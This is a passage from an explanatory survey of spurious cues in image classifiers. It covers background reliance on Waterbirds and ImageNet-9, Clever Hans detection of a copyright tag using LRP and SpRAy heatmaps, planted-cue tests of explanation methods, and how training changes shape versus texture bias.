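| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures, or 95%, but wrong about every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Average accuracy can hide this failure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of the four groups, which would be zero for this classifier.

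In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an average accuracy of 93.6%, but its worst-group accuracy was 74.9%. When they removed the 240 mismatched pictures from the training set, average accuracy fell to 68.4% and worst-group accuracy to 33.4%. Without those pictures, the type of bird and the background always agree in training, as colour and shape do in Scimeca and colleagues' training pictures, so a network can predict the labels equally well from either one.

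Waterbirds therefore shows that a network can learn to use the background when designers make it a good predictor. It doesn't measure how often such correlations occur in ordinary collections, or how much networks trained on those collections depend on them. Testing ImageNet-trained networks on ImageNet-9 addresses that question, because nobody deliberately built the correlation into ImageNet. The 6.0-point gap for ResNet-50 is much milder than a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%.

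Roder and Schweighofer propose AutoBackSwap, which breaks the correlation between object and background by making new training pictures. They label patches of a few hundred pictures (287 for Waterbirds) by hand as object or background, and train a small network to label the rest. An image generator fills in the hole where each object was. The method then resizes, moves or rotates the objects and pastes them onto backgrounds from all the classes.

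AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 33.4% to 92.2% when the original training set had no mismatched pictures. The next-best method reached 79.1%, and it needed the exact outline of every bird. Realistic backgrounds mattered little. Filling the holes with an image generator was only about 2 points better than simple methods such as using the picture's average colour. Patch labels that missed parts of the bird did much more harm than unrealistic backgrounds.

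This improvement is good evidence that the background caused the earlier errors. Both networks learned from pasted birds, so familiarity with composites cannot explain it, although the resizing and rotation may have contributed. AutoBackSwap did not help on a set of computer-generated dogs in which all the breeds shared one background during training. Worst-group accuracy was 88.9% with the method and 89.1% without it, because the network already handled new backgrounds well and had little to gain.

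### Choosing how badly the scene fits

ImageNet-9 divides backgrounds into those from the object's own class and those from any class. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto 1,137 ImageNet scenes from which they had removed the original object. They ranked the combinations by how different the object's class was from the scene's original class, rather than dividing them into two groups. In all 35 models they tested, including CLIP, accuracy fell as this difference grew, and was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the most distant combinations than for the closest.

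The measure of difference comes from the weights that ten ImageNet classifiers assign to each class. Two classes are close if the classifiers recognise them by similar features. This is slightly circular, since some of the same classifiers took the test, but Bersch and colleagues found the same decline with measures based on separately trained networks. The curves had different shapes when they measured distance by word meanings in WordNet or by CLIP's text encoder. Visual resemblance between classes, as classifiers learn it, therefore predicts the loss, and "semantic distance" in the title is a loose name for that. Accuracy fell with distance on average, but it rose on a minority of scenes, which were more often human-made than natural.

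The search for adversarial backgrounds also raised the question of whether difficult combinations are difficult for networks in general. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) considered all 40,320 ways to pair eight kinds of object one-to-one with eight kinds of background. Li used twenty ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest assignment, which put airplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea, and then tested it on other classifiers and on new photographs. Average accuracy was 50.3% over random assignments and 43.7% on the hardest one.

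The drop of 6.6 points is much less striking than the 87.5% figure, but it supports a more general conclusion, because one fixed rule was tested on classifiers and pictures that were not used to choose it. The classifiers with the lowest ImageNet accuracy lost the most, which fits Xiao and colleagues' earlier observation. The drop also varied widely across objects. When airplanes, trucks, buildings and the sea were excluded, the drop under the hardest assignment was only about 3 points.

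### Models that combine pictures and text

Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text, and many can classify a picture from a written list of classes without further training. Waterbirds tests these models differently because they aren't trained on its planted correlation. Roder and Schweighofer measured a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% for CLIP. Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, reached 70.6% when instructed in the prompt to ignore the background, and did much worse without that instruction.

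The background explains only part of CLIP's low score. The model's average accuracy was 60.0% on a task with two answers, so it may also have had trouble identifying which birds count as waterbirds. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) improved CLIP's and SigLIP's classification by giving them the names of 200 species and grouping the answers afterwards.

Sahoo and colleagues still found an effect of the background under these better conditions. They moved the same bird between land and water backgrounds, and compared the result with a change to another background of the same type. Changing the type shifted the model's margin, the difference between its two highest class scores. This shift may not change the answer, so it may not show up in accuracy, but it matters for systems that answer only when confident. With the threshold set to accept about 80% of pictures,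 the acceptance rate of the least-accepted group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate.

Vision-language models show a similar dependence on context when asked what a picture contains. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked models whether the object was there. They also asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture, which controls for editing artefacts as Mixed-Same does. They define reliance on context as the error rate on the first question minus the error rate on the second. This measure also predicted which models would report absent objects in unedited photographs. By contrast, across 18 models, error rates on questions about random objects were almost unrelated to errors about absent objects that the scene suggested.

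For some of these models, removing the scene improves recognition. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA named 71% of objects correctly on a masked background and 62% in the full scene, while InternVL did better with the scene. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that removing the background helped LLaVA-type models when the object was fully visible but hurt them when a silhouette covered the object.

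Measuring how often the background overrides the object requires recording whether each wrong answer matches the background, which the results above don't show. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) reports this for video frames in which a person performing one action appears in the setting of another. CLIP named the person's action in 4.3% of cases, the background's action in 15.1%, and neither in the remaining four fifths. The comparison puts the person's action at a disadvantage because a single frame shows no movement. The background's effect was much stronger in some settings. On backgrounds from weather forecasts, 89.1% of the answers were "presenting weather forecast".

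### What else changes with the background

Changing an object's background can introduce mismatches in lighting and scale, and an edge that was faint against grass may stand out against snow. The same-class control removes only part of this problem. Most fish photographs are blue or green, for example, so backgrounds from an object's own class probably match its colour and lighting better than those from other classes, and the BG-gap includes the effect of that closer match.

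Li checked the effect of pasting alone by putting each object back onto its own surroundings. The main comparison includes only the classifiers whose number of correct answers changed by no more than 8 in 800 in this check. On the new photographs, 14 of the 20 classifiers met this limit. Blurring or trimming the edges of the objects left the drop almost unchanged. Bersch and colleagues found that the drop remained after they controlled statistically for the object's size, position and edges. Pasting artefacts are therefore unlikely to explain either result.

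Clutter is harder to rule out. Li also tested the objects on plain grey. Compared with that baseline, buildings lowered accuracy on airplanes by 51 points and clouds by 4. Unfamiliarity seems a poor explanation for the drop with buildings, since they appear in 37% of the airplane photographs in the collection Li used. Buildings also have many straight edges that could interfere with recognizing an airplane's outline, while clouds have few. None of the 64 combinations clearly raised accuracy above the grey baseline, even those that should look most natural, such as an airplane against the sky.

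The scenes can also contain leftovers of the removed object. In Bersch and colleagues' study, six representative models averaged 13.3% accuracy on background-only pictures over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Bersch and colleagues had filled the holes with a neural network under human supervision, a kind of tool that Xiao and colleagues had avoided. *Corner Cases* (2025) found that scenes filled in by a similar method still contained cues to the class. Those cues may be ordinary scenery, or the filling may have added some, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figure.

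Even an accurate measurement of how much a network responds to a background swap does not show what the response means. *DECAF* (You, 2026) examined 72 models on ImageNet-9 by revealing a picture and its background-swapped version step by step and comparing the model's scores. It divided the difference between the scores into three components, for differences that kept the same direction throughout, reversed along the way, or became large and then vanished once both pictures were complete. Among cases with nearly the same total response but different behaviour in separate tests, the largest component matched the behaviour 96.4% of the time. The size of the response matched it 35.0% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among three options.

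### When a background is legitimate evidence

People use backgrounds too. Xiao and colleagues point out that the scene may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted, and they call reliance on backgrounds "a nuanced question". Under the earlier definition, a background is a spurious cue, because water in a picture doesn't make it a picture of a duck. But ducks do live near water, so the background is connected to the object outside any particular dataset, unlike a photographer's watermark.

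Ignoring backgrounds may reduce accuracy less than it first appears. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Rand pictures, where the background is no help, and its BG-gap disappeared. It scored 73.2% on original photographs, compared with 86.0% for a network trained on originals, but most of this loss seems to come from training on composites. A network trained on Mixed-Same pictures, which are also composites but have informative backgrounds, scored only 75.0% on the originals. By that comparison, making the background uninformative lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

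Whether a network gives the background too much weight depends on the pictures it will meet. The Waterbirds counts make this concrete. Among training pictures on land, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3,498 to 56, or about 62 to 1. Suppose that a classifier combines the two cues by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

odds of waterbird on land = (56 / 3,498) × *r*

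Here *r* is how many times more likely a waterbird is to have this appearance than a landbird. If *r* is 40, the odds that the bird is a waterbird are 0.64, so the classifier predicts "landbird". On water, where there are 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds, the odds for the same bird would be about 230 to 1.

This imaginary classifier uses both cues exactly as its training data warrant, yet it misclassifies waterbirds on land unless the bird is very distinctive. Low worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network has neglected the object or combined the cues badly. Ignoring the background would make the classifier less accurate on average wherever the training proportions hold. But on a coast where waterbirds often come ashore, the factor of 62 would be wrong and the classifier would make many mistakes.

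## Clever Hans detections: finding a spurious cue and proving it matters

Researchers replace backgrounds because they already suspect that classifiers use them. To find cues that few people would think to test, such as copyright notices in horse pictures, researchers inspect explanations of a classifier's answers. They then edit pictures to check whether changing the cue changes those answers.

A classifier that gets right answers because of a spurious cue is called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that people around 1900 believed could count. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, say that Hans got the answer right about 90% of the time by reading the questioner's reaction. He could not answer when he could not see a human face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*), which showed that he depended on that cue.

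### Two classifiers with equal scores on horses

The best-known case in image classification comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object.

One was a Fisher-vector classifier, a design older than today's deep networks. It measures the edges in many small patches of a greyscale version of the picture, summarises how they compare with 256 typical kinds of patch, and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The summary has separate parts for the whole picture and for seven smaller areas, including the four quarters, so a pattern in the bottom-left corner has its own place in it. The other was a deep CNN trained on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC 2012.

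The table gives their average precision, which reaches 100% when a classifier ranks every picture containing the object above every picture without it.

| Class | Fisher-vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Cow | 47.60% | 61.10% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

The two classifiers were almost equal on horses, although the Fisher-vector classifier was much worse on cows and sheep. In hindsight that looks suspicious, but horses might have been easier to recognise.

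About a fifth of the horse pictures in the PASCAL VOC competition came from the same horse-themed website and had a copyright tag along the bottom, often in the left corner. The tag appeared in both training and test pictures, so using it raised the test score. According to Samek and Müller, the competition's organisers and participants overlooked the tag for years.

### Tracing a score back to the pixels

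Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from the score for a class and passes it back through the classifier, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

Here *R*ⱼ is the relevance of unit *j*, and *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of input *i* to that unit, usually the input's value multiplied by the connecting weight. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the pixels' shares add up to the original score. A heatmap displays these shares as colours.

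A tiny invented network shows the arithmetic. It has two inputs, a tag with strength 1 and a horse's body with strength 2, and two intermediate units, A and B:

A = 3 × tag + 0.5 × body = 3 + 1 = 4

B = 1 × tag + 1.5 × body = 1 + 3 = 4

horse score = 1 × A + 0.5 × B = 4 + 2 = 6

In the backward pass, A receives a relevance of 4 and B receives 2. The tag supplied three quarters of A and one quarter of B, so its relevance is ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 2 = 3.5. The body's relevance is ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 2 = 2.5, and the two relevances add up to 6.

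Removing the tag would lower the score to 2.5. If the network outputs "horse" whenever the score is above 2, its output would not change, even though the tag had more than half the relevance. A large share of the relevance therefore does not prove that a cue determines the output. In this network, the score falls by exactly the tag's relevance because the units only add up their inputs. Real networks also contain thresholds and other nonlinear steps, so removing a cue can change the score by more or less than the cue's relevance.

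For the deep network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a version of the rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. For the Fisher-vector classifier, they spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which gives coarser heatmaps. On a tagged picture, relevance was concentrated on the tag for the Fisher-vector classifier and on the horse and rider for the deep network.

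### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Inspecting thousands of heatmaps by eye is slow, and a person may miss a pattern that appears in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person needs to look at only a few examples from each group. It has four steps:

1. *Compute the heatmaps.* LRP produces one for each picture of a class, such as all the horses in the test set.
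2. *Shrink them.* Each heatmap becomes a grid of 20 × 20 numbers, which makes pictures of different sizes comparable. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. *Cluster them.* The method links each heatmap to the few that are most similar to it, and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. *Inspect the clusters.* A person looks at the heatmaps and pictures in each group and decides what they have in common.

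The third step uses spectral clustering. It records the links in a matrix *W*, with 1 for a linked pair of heatmaps and 0 otherwise, and puts each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal of a second matrix, *D*. It then calculates the eigenvalues of *D* − *W*, which describe how the links are arranged. Lapuschkin and colleagues rescaled *D* − *W* to compare classes of different sizes.

Suppose there are four heatmaps, with the first linked to the second and the third to the fourth. The eigenvalues of the rescaled matrix are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The number of zeros equals the number of separate groups, here two. If the second heatmap is also linked to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. Only one is zero now, but the low second value and the jump after it, called the eigengap, still suggest two loosely connected groups.

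For the Fisher-vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the jumps came after the third and fourth eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four groups: a horse with its rider, a tag on an upright picture, a tag on a wide picture, and the hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The deep network's heatmaps formed a single group. The photographs themselves also formed a single group, so clustering them without the heatmaps would not have revealed the tag.

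The tag's heatmaps formed two groups because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, and the tag appeared in different places in portrait and landscape images. The method is therefore well suited to cues with a fixed position. Heatmaps for a logo that could appear anywhere would probably be scattered among the others.

### Removing the tag from horses and adding it to a car

The evidence so far consists of heatmaps. To test whether the tag mattered, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited it out of horse pictures. The Fisher-vector classifier then failed to recognise the horse in their examples, while the deep network's score barely changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher-vector classifier labelled this picture as a horse only after they added the tag.

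The edits changed a small area and left the animal or car intact, so they are good evidence that the tag can decide the Fisher-vector classifier's answer. But they were made on individual pictures and do not show how often this happens. Since only about a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag, removing every tag could make the classifier miss at most about a fifth of the horses. It would have to recognise the rest from something else, such as the hurdles.

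A comparison over the whole test set supports the demonstrations. The Fisher-vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the deep network found similar shares of both. If the tagged pictures were easier to classify, the deep network should have done better on them too.

Such comparisons can mislead, however, because images that share one property often share others. The deep network also did better on images of horses with hurdles, but its heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, not the hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the network was responding to horses photographed from the front in mid-jump. They based this conclusion on heatmaps alone, and erasing the hurdles from the images would test it.

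The contrast between the two classifiers does not show that deep networks avoid such cues. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the contrast. The Fisher-vector classifier summarizes parts of the picture separately, which makes a cue in a fixed corner easy to use, and the deep network had already learned about animals from ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses. The classifiers shared a test set but differed in both design and training data, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered more.

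### Blue borders on aeroplane pictures

The deep network also had a spurious cue. It required square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded oblong photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. In many aeroplane photographs, this added plain blue bands at the top and bottom. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane heatmaps with high relevance on these bands. The researchers had missed this pattern when they inspected the heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

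They then changed the strips and measured the average effect on the aeroplane score. On pictures with aeroplanes, every alternative to repeating the edge pixels lowered the score. Random noise lowered it most. Plain sky blue lowered it less than cropping the picture or using a random colour did. On pictures without aeroplanes, noise and mirrored strips also lowered the score, while a suitable plain colour raised it by comparison.

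Noise could lower a score just because it looks strange. That explains the sky-blue result less well, because the sky-blue strips are as artificial as the randomly coloured ones. This test covers the whole class, so it is more systematic than the published edits of the horse tag, but it measures changes in the score, which may not change the network's answer. The network probably did not depend mainly on the borders, since most of the relevance for the aeroplane class was on the aeroplanes themselves.

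### What a heatmap leaves open

A heatmap shows where the relevance is, but not which property of that region the classifier used. Relevance on a copyright tag could come from its letters, its colour or the sharp edges around it. Adding a tag with different words, or a plain rectangle of the same size, would help distinguish these possibilities.

The problem is worse for a property that is spread over the whole picture. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compares the pixels of a product photograph with those of the most similar photographs of intact products. Its heatmaps mostly marked the real defects, but also showed some unexplained relevance in the background. The researchers then divided the relevance by spatial frequency as well as position, which separates fine grain from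 broad patches of light and dark, and found that most of the background relevance came from the fine grain.

That grain depended on how a program had shrunk the photographs. When Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a method that smooths the picture while shrinking it, the share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the input slightly to keep the detector from using the grain almost eliminated the loss in performance. Part of the loss may be due to calibration, because smoothing lowered every product's score and pushed some defective ones below the threshold. Even so, the detector had been using grain unrelated to defects, and an ordinary heatmap would not have identified it.

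Heatmaps can also be unstable. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020), LRP gave positive relevance to a lamppost in a picture that the network VGG-16 had classified as a castle. The researchers then made many slightly different versions of the network by randomly switching off some of its units. The castle's relevance stayed positive in nearly all of them, but the lamppost's was sometimes negative. Someone who saw only the original heatmap could easily have concluded that the network used lampposts to recognise castles.

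A person also has to decide whether a cue is spurious. That is easy for a copyright tag but harder for the hurdles, which are part of a real sport involving horses. Water behind a duck raises the same question, as does the water in the lower part of boat pictures. That water was the Fisher-vector classifier's main cue for boats, and the classifier labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

A classifier may use a spurious cue even if SpRAy finds no suspicious group. SpRAy compares the heatmaps of one class with each other, so a cue that appeared in the same place in every picture of the class might produce one large group and no eigengap. SpRAy could also miss other cues, just as a search by hand missed the padding.

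### Cues planted to test the explanations

In the horse case, nobody knew in advance which cue the classifier was using, so there was no known answer to check the heatmaps against. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) created one by planting the cues themselves. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training pictures of one class, using hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and dog photographs.

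To check that a network had learned the cue, they added it to pictures the network had not assigned to the chosen class and counted how many moved into that class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% moved, and normal if fewer than 10% moved for any cue or class. This is the same kind of test as adding a copyright tag to a picture of a car, but run on many pictures.

They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network. Their measure of similarity is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the results for four heatmap methods on the hand X-rays with the tag. The "ideal" heatmap marks only the tag.

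| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network and ideal, tagged pictures | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network and ideal, tagged pictures | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks, untagged pictures | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the methods can mark a visible tag that a network relies on, but the second shows that they also mark the tag, somewhat less clearly, when the network does not rely on it. For the dog photographs, the simplest method's heatmaps resembled the ideal heatmap more for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71), which is the reverse of what should happen. A bright spot on a tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it until somebody removes the tag and checks whether the answer changes. None of the methods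 reliably revealed the blurred background.

The third row represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and sees only pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not reveal the problem. Their numbers clearly support this only for Guided Backprop, whose heatmaps were much the same for both networks. The other methods' heatmaps differed considerably between the two networks, but a developer would usually have no normal network to compare with, and the difference would not point to a tag that was absent from the pictures.

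A study with 200 participants tested more directly whether explanations help people. Participants saw a dog classifier's predictions, some with explanations, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend using the classifier. Besides SmoothGrad heatmaps, the study tested a method that lists the training pictures that most influenced an answer, and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user chooses.

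| Median rating of the spurious classifier | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people who had not been warned more cautious, but their median rating was still neutral. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV tended to reject the classifier that relied on the spurious cue. TCAV needs someone to name the concept first, so it is better for checking a suspected cue than for finding an unsuspected one.

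These results are compatible with the discovery of the copyright tag. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP or SpRAy, and the developer in their experiment saw no pictures with the cue, whereas SpRAy searched a test set in which a fifth of the horse pictures contained it. Their experiment is mainly evidence against relying on a few heatmaps for reassurance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations when the cue is unknown and argues that some may be effective after all.

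### Models trained without class labels

Developers often build classifiers on a network, such as CLIP, that someone else has trained without class labels. If such a network gives too much weight to a spurious cue, every classifier built on it can inherit the problem.

These networks have no class score to trace back, so Kauffmann and colleagues instead explained what makes two pictures similar to a network. The network represents each picture as a list of numbers, and two pictures are similar if their lists are. The BiLRP method applies relevance propagation to both pictures and shows which pairs of regions, one from each picture, make the lists similar. Part of the similarity CLIP found between two photographs of garbage trucks came from a written logo in the corner. For pictures of fish, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded mainly to the people in the photographs.

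Kauffmann and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on these networks, for 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish, and tested both suspicions. They added a logo to every truck picture so that the logo no longer helped distinguish the classes. For the fish, they kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes.

| Network | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, only with people |
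|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and that of the other models by less than one, so it did not make the trucks much harder to see. CLIP's accuracy recovered to 85.0% when Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. The BiLRP maps and these two interventions make a more complete case than the one for the horse tag, although the logo's effect on accuracy is much smaller than the flipped answers on individual pictures might suggest.

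The evidence about people and fish is weaker because the researchers selected pictures instead of editing them. A fish in someone's hands may be harder to recognise for other reasons, and the network trained with labels also lost 2 points. Barlow Twins lost 5.5 points more than that network, but SimCLR lost only 1.6 more.

The networks probably favour these cues because of how they learned. CLIP learned to match images with their captions, and text in an image often helps with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to produce similar representations for different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle is likely to appear in most of the crops.

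A detector can pick up the same cue when the only PASCAL VOC class labels are "horse" and "not horse". In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained an anomaly detector to treat ImageNet pictures as normal and PASCAL VOC's horses as anomalies. The tag in the corner received a higher anomaly score than the horse in some pictures, as did bars and fences in others. The heatmap's values add up to the detector's final score, so there is less doubt that the tag contributed. But the published evidence still consists of heatmaps, which don't show whether the detector would miss those horses without the tag.

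### Text on COVID-19 scans

Kauffmann and colleagues also built a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using data chosen to imitate conditions early in the pandemic, when few scans of the disease were available. They combined 2,597 older scans without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with a GitHub collection of 342 scans with the disease and 193 without. The classifier used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images.

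The model's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It wrongly labelled 14% of healthy scans as COVID-19, including 40% of those from GitHub but none of those from the NIH. The test set contained only 25 healthy GitHub scans, so the 40% figure is based on about ten errors and the exact rate is uncertain.

BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP rated pairs of COVID-19 scans as similar because of writing on them. Kauffmann and colleagues infer that the classifier relied on this writing and therefore had trouble telling the GitHub scans apart. That is plausible, but other cues could also explain the error rates. Every COVID-19 scan came from GitHub, so any difference between the GitHub and NIH collections, such as contrast or scanner type, would have been a useful cue. In the training set, labelling every GitHub scan as COVID-19 and every NIH scan as healthy would have been right for 2,824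 of 2,992 scans, or 94%. Erasing the writing from the GitHub scans and adding it to healthy ones would show how much of the 40% it explains.

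## How cue use varies with training, domain and class

Writing on a scan can help a classifier detect COVID-19 only if the two are correlated in the training pictures. The usefulness of shape and texture also depends on the training pictures, so researchers have altered those pictures and measured the effect on shape bias. The shape bias of a single architecture, ResNet-50, has ranged from 13% to 81% depending only on how it was trained.

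### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that CNNs prefer texture because texture is enough to classify most of ImageNet. To test this, they built Stylized-ImageNet, in which each ImageNet photograph keeps its label and layout but takes its texture from a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Two lemur images may have the brushstrokes of a seascape and a portrait respectively, so texture no longer predicts the class.

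They made these pictures with AdaIN, a much faster kind of style transfer than the one behind the conflict images. AdaIN passes the photograph and the painting through a CNN and adjusts the responses of each filter to match the painting's average and spread:

new response = *σ*(painting) × (response − *μ*(photo)) / *σ*(photo) + *μ*(painting)

Here *μ* is the mean of the filter's responses over the whole picture and *σ* is their standard deviation. If a filter's responses at two positions in the photograph are 1 and 3, their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1. If its responses to the painting have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the adjusted responses are 6 and 14. The second position still has the stronger response, which preserves the layout, but the mean and standard deviation now match the painting's. Another network then turns the adjusted responses back into a picture.

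BagNets, which use only small patches of an image, are a check on whether the repainting removed the useful texture. The table shows how often the correct class was among a network's top five predictions when it was trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel windows | 80.3% | 29.3% |
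| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Networks that can use only small windows of an image classify the repainted pictures very poorly, while ResNet-50, which can combine information across the picture, loses much less accuracy. Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the conflict images from 22% to 81%. Its starting weights came from training on ImageNet, so the new training reversed an existing preference for texture.

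The rise may overstate how much the network's general use of shape changed. A network trained on Stylized-ImageNet learns that surfaces produced by style transfer carry no information about the class, and the conflict images have surfaces of this kind too. Geirhos and colleagues deliberately used different techniques for training and testing, which reduces the problem but does not remove it, because both techniques match statistics of a CNN's filter responses. Stylised training gave little or no benefit on Doshi and colleagues' anagrams, which contain no conflicting texture, although they test only the arrangement of parts.

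### Crops, colour changes and noise

Hermann and colleagues raised shape bias without using textures from other images. They began with random cropping, a standard step in ImageNet training that cuts out a piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it, and enlarges it to full size. A crop that small might show only a dog's fur, so the network often has to name the dog without seeing its outline.

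They replaced the random crops with crops from the centre of each picture and trained four CNNs both ways.

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% |

All four gave more shape answers with centre crops, so the change was not only a drop in texture answers. They still chose texture more often than shape.

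Hermann and colleagues then returned to random crops and added other changes to ResNet-50's training one after another. At first they applied each change to half of the images.

| Change added | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% |
| Blur | 30.7% |
| Noise | 36.1% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% |
| Alterations applied to 75% of pictures | 55.2% |
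| 270 passes through the data instead of 90 | 62.2% |

Larger crops produced the biggest single increase, 12.6 percentage points, but the size of each increase depends on the changes made before it. Noise added only 5.4 points in this sequence, compared with 11.2 when it was the only change. Hermann and colleagues call the effects additive, but colour distortion, blur and noise together raised the score by 16.6 points, less than the 23.2-point sum of their separate effects (6.3, 5.7 and 11.2). These effects partly overlap, presumably because all three changes make surface detail less reliable.

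Other training recipes lower shape bias, so a newer recipe does not necessarily make a network favour shape. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports shape biases of 13% and 17% for two ready-made recipes, both below the 22% in the original experiment.

### Architecture or data as the cause

Kayyam argues that texture bias comes from the architecture of CNNs and that more data will not fix it. In this account, small filters favour fine local detail, and pooling, which merges responses from neighbouring positions, discards the spatial relations that define an object's overall form. Geirhos and colleagues disagree and say the bias is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data".

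The training experiments refute the claim that texture bias is architectural, if "architectural" means that a CNN must prefer texture. The same ResNet-50 preferred texture after ordinary training and shape after either of two quite different changes to its training images. The letter results also showed that networks trained directly to name shapes had no special difficulty. Hermann and colleagues ran the same comparison with the style-transfer images and with ImageNet photographs under 19 kinds of distortion, such as fog and motion blur. For the distorted photographs, the network had to name either the object or the distortion. Both architectures could learn the shape task here too, although only the letters allow a fair comparison of difficulty.

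Removing convolution also has little effect on shape bias. Hermann and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 in which local self-attention replaces every convolutional layer. Its shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version trained with the same settings. In Kayyam's own experiment with squares and circles, a plain feed-forward network also followed texture, although it has neither small windows nor pooling. The preference in that experiment must therefore have at least one other cause, possibly the larger area that the texture covered.

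Architecture still has some effect. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on three tasks: classifying images, identifying how far an image had been rotated, and recognising altered copies of the same image. They then froze the convolutional layers and trained new final layers to classify ImageNet images.

| Training task | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the class | 29.8% | 21.9% |
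| Name the rotation | 47.0% | 32.3% |
| Recognise altered copies | 29.9% | 14.4% |

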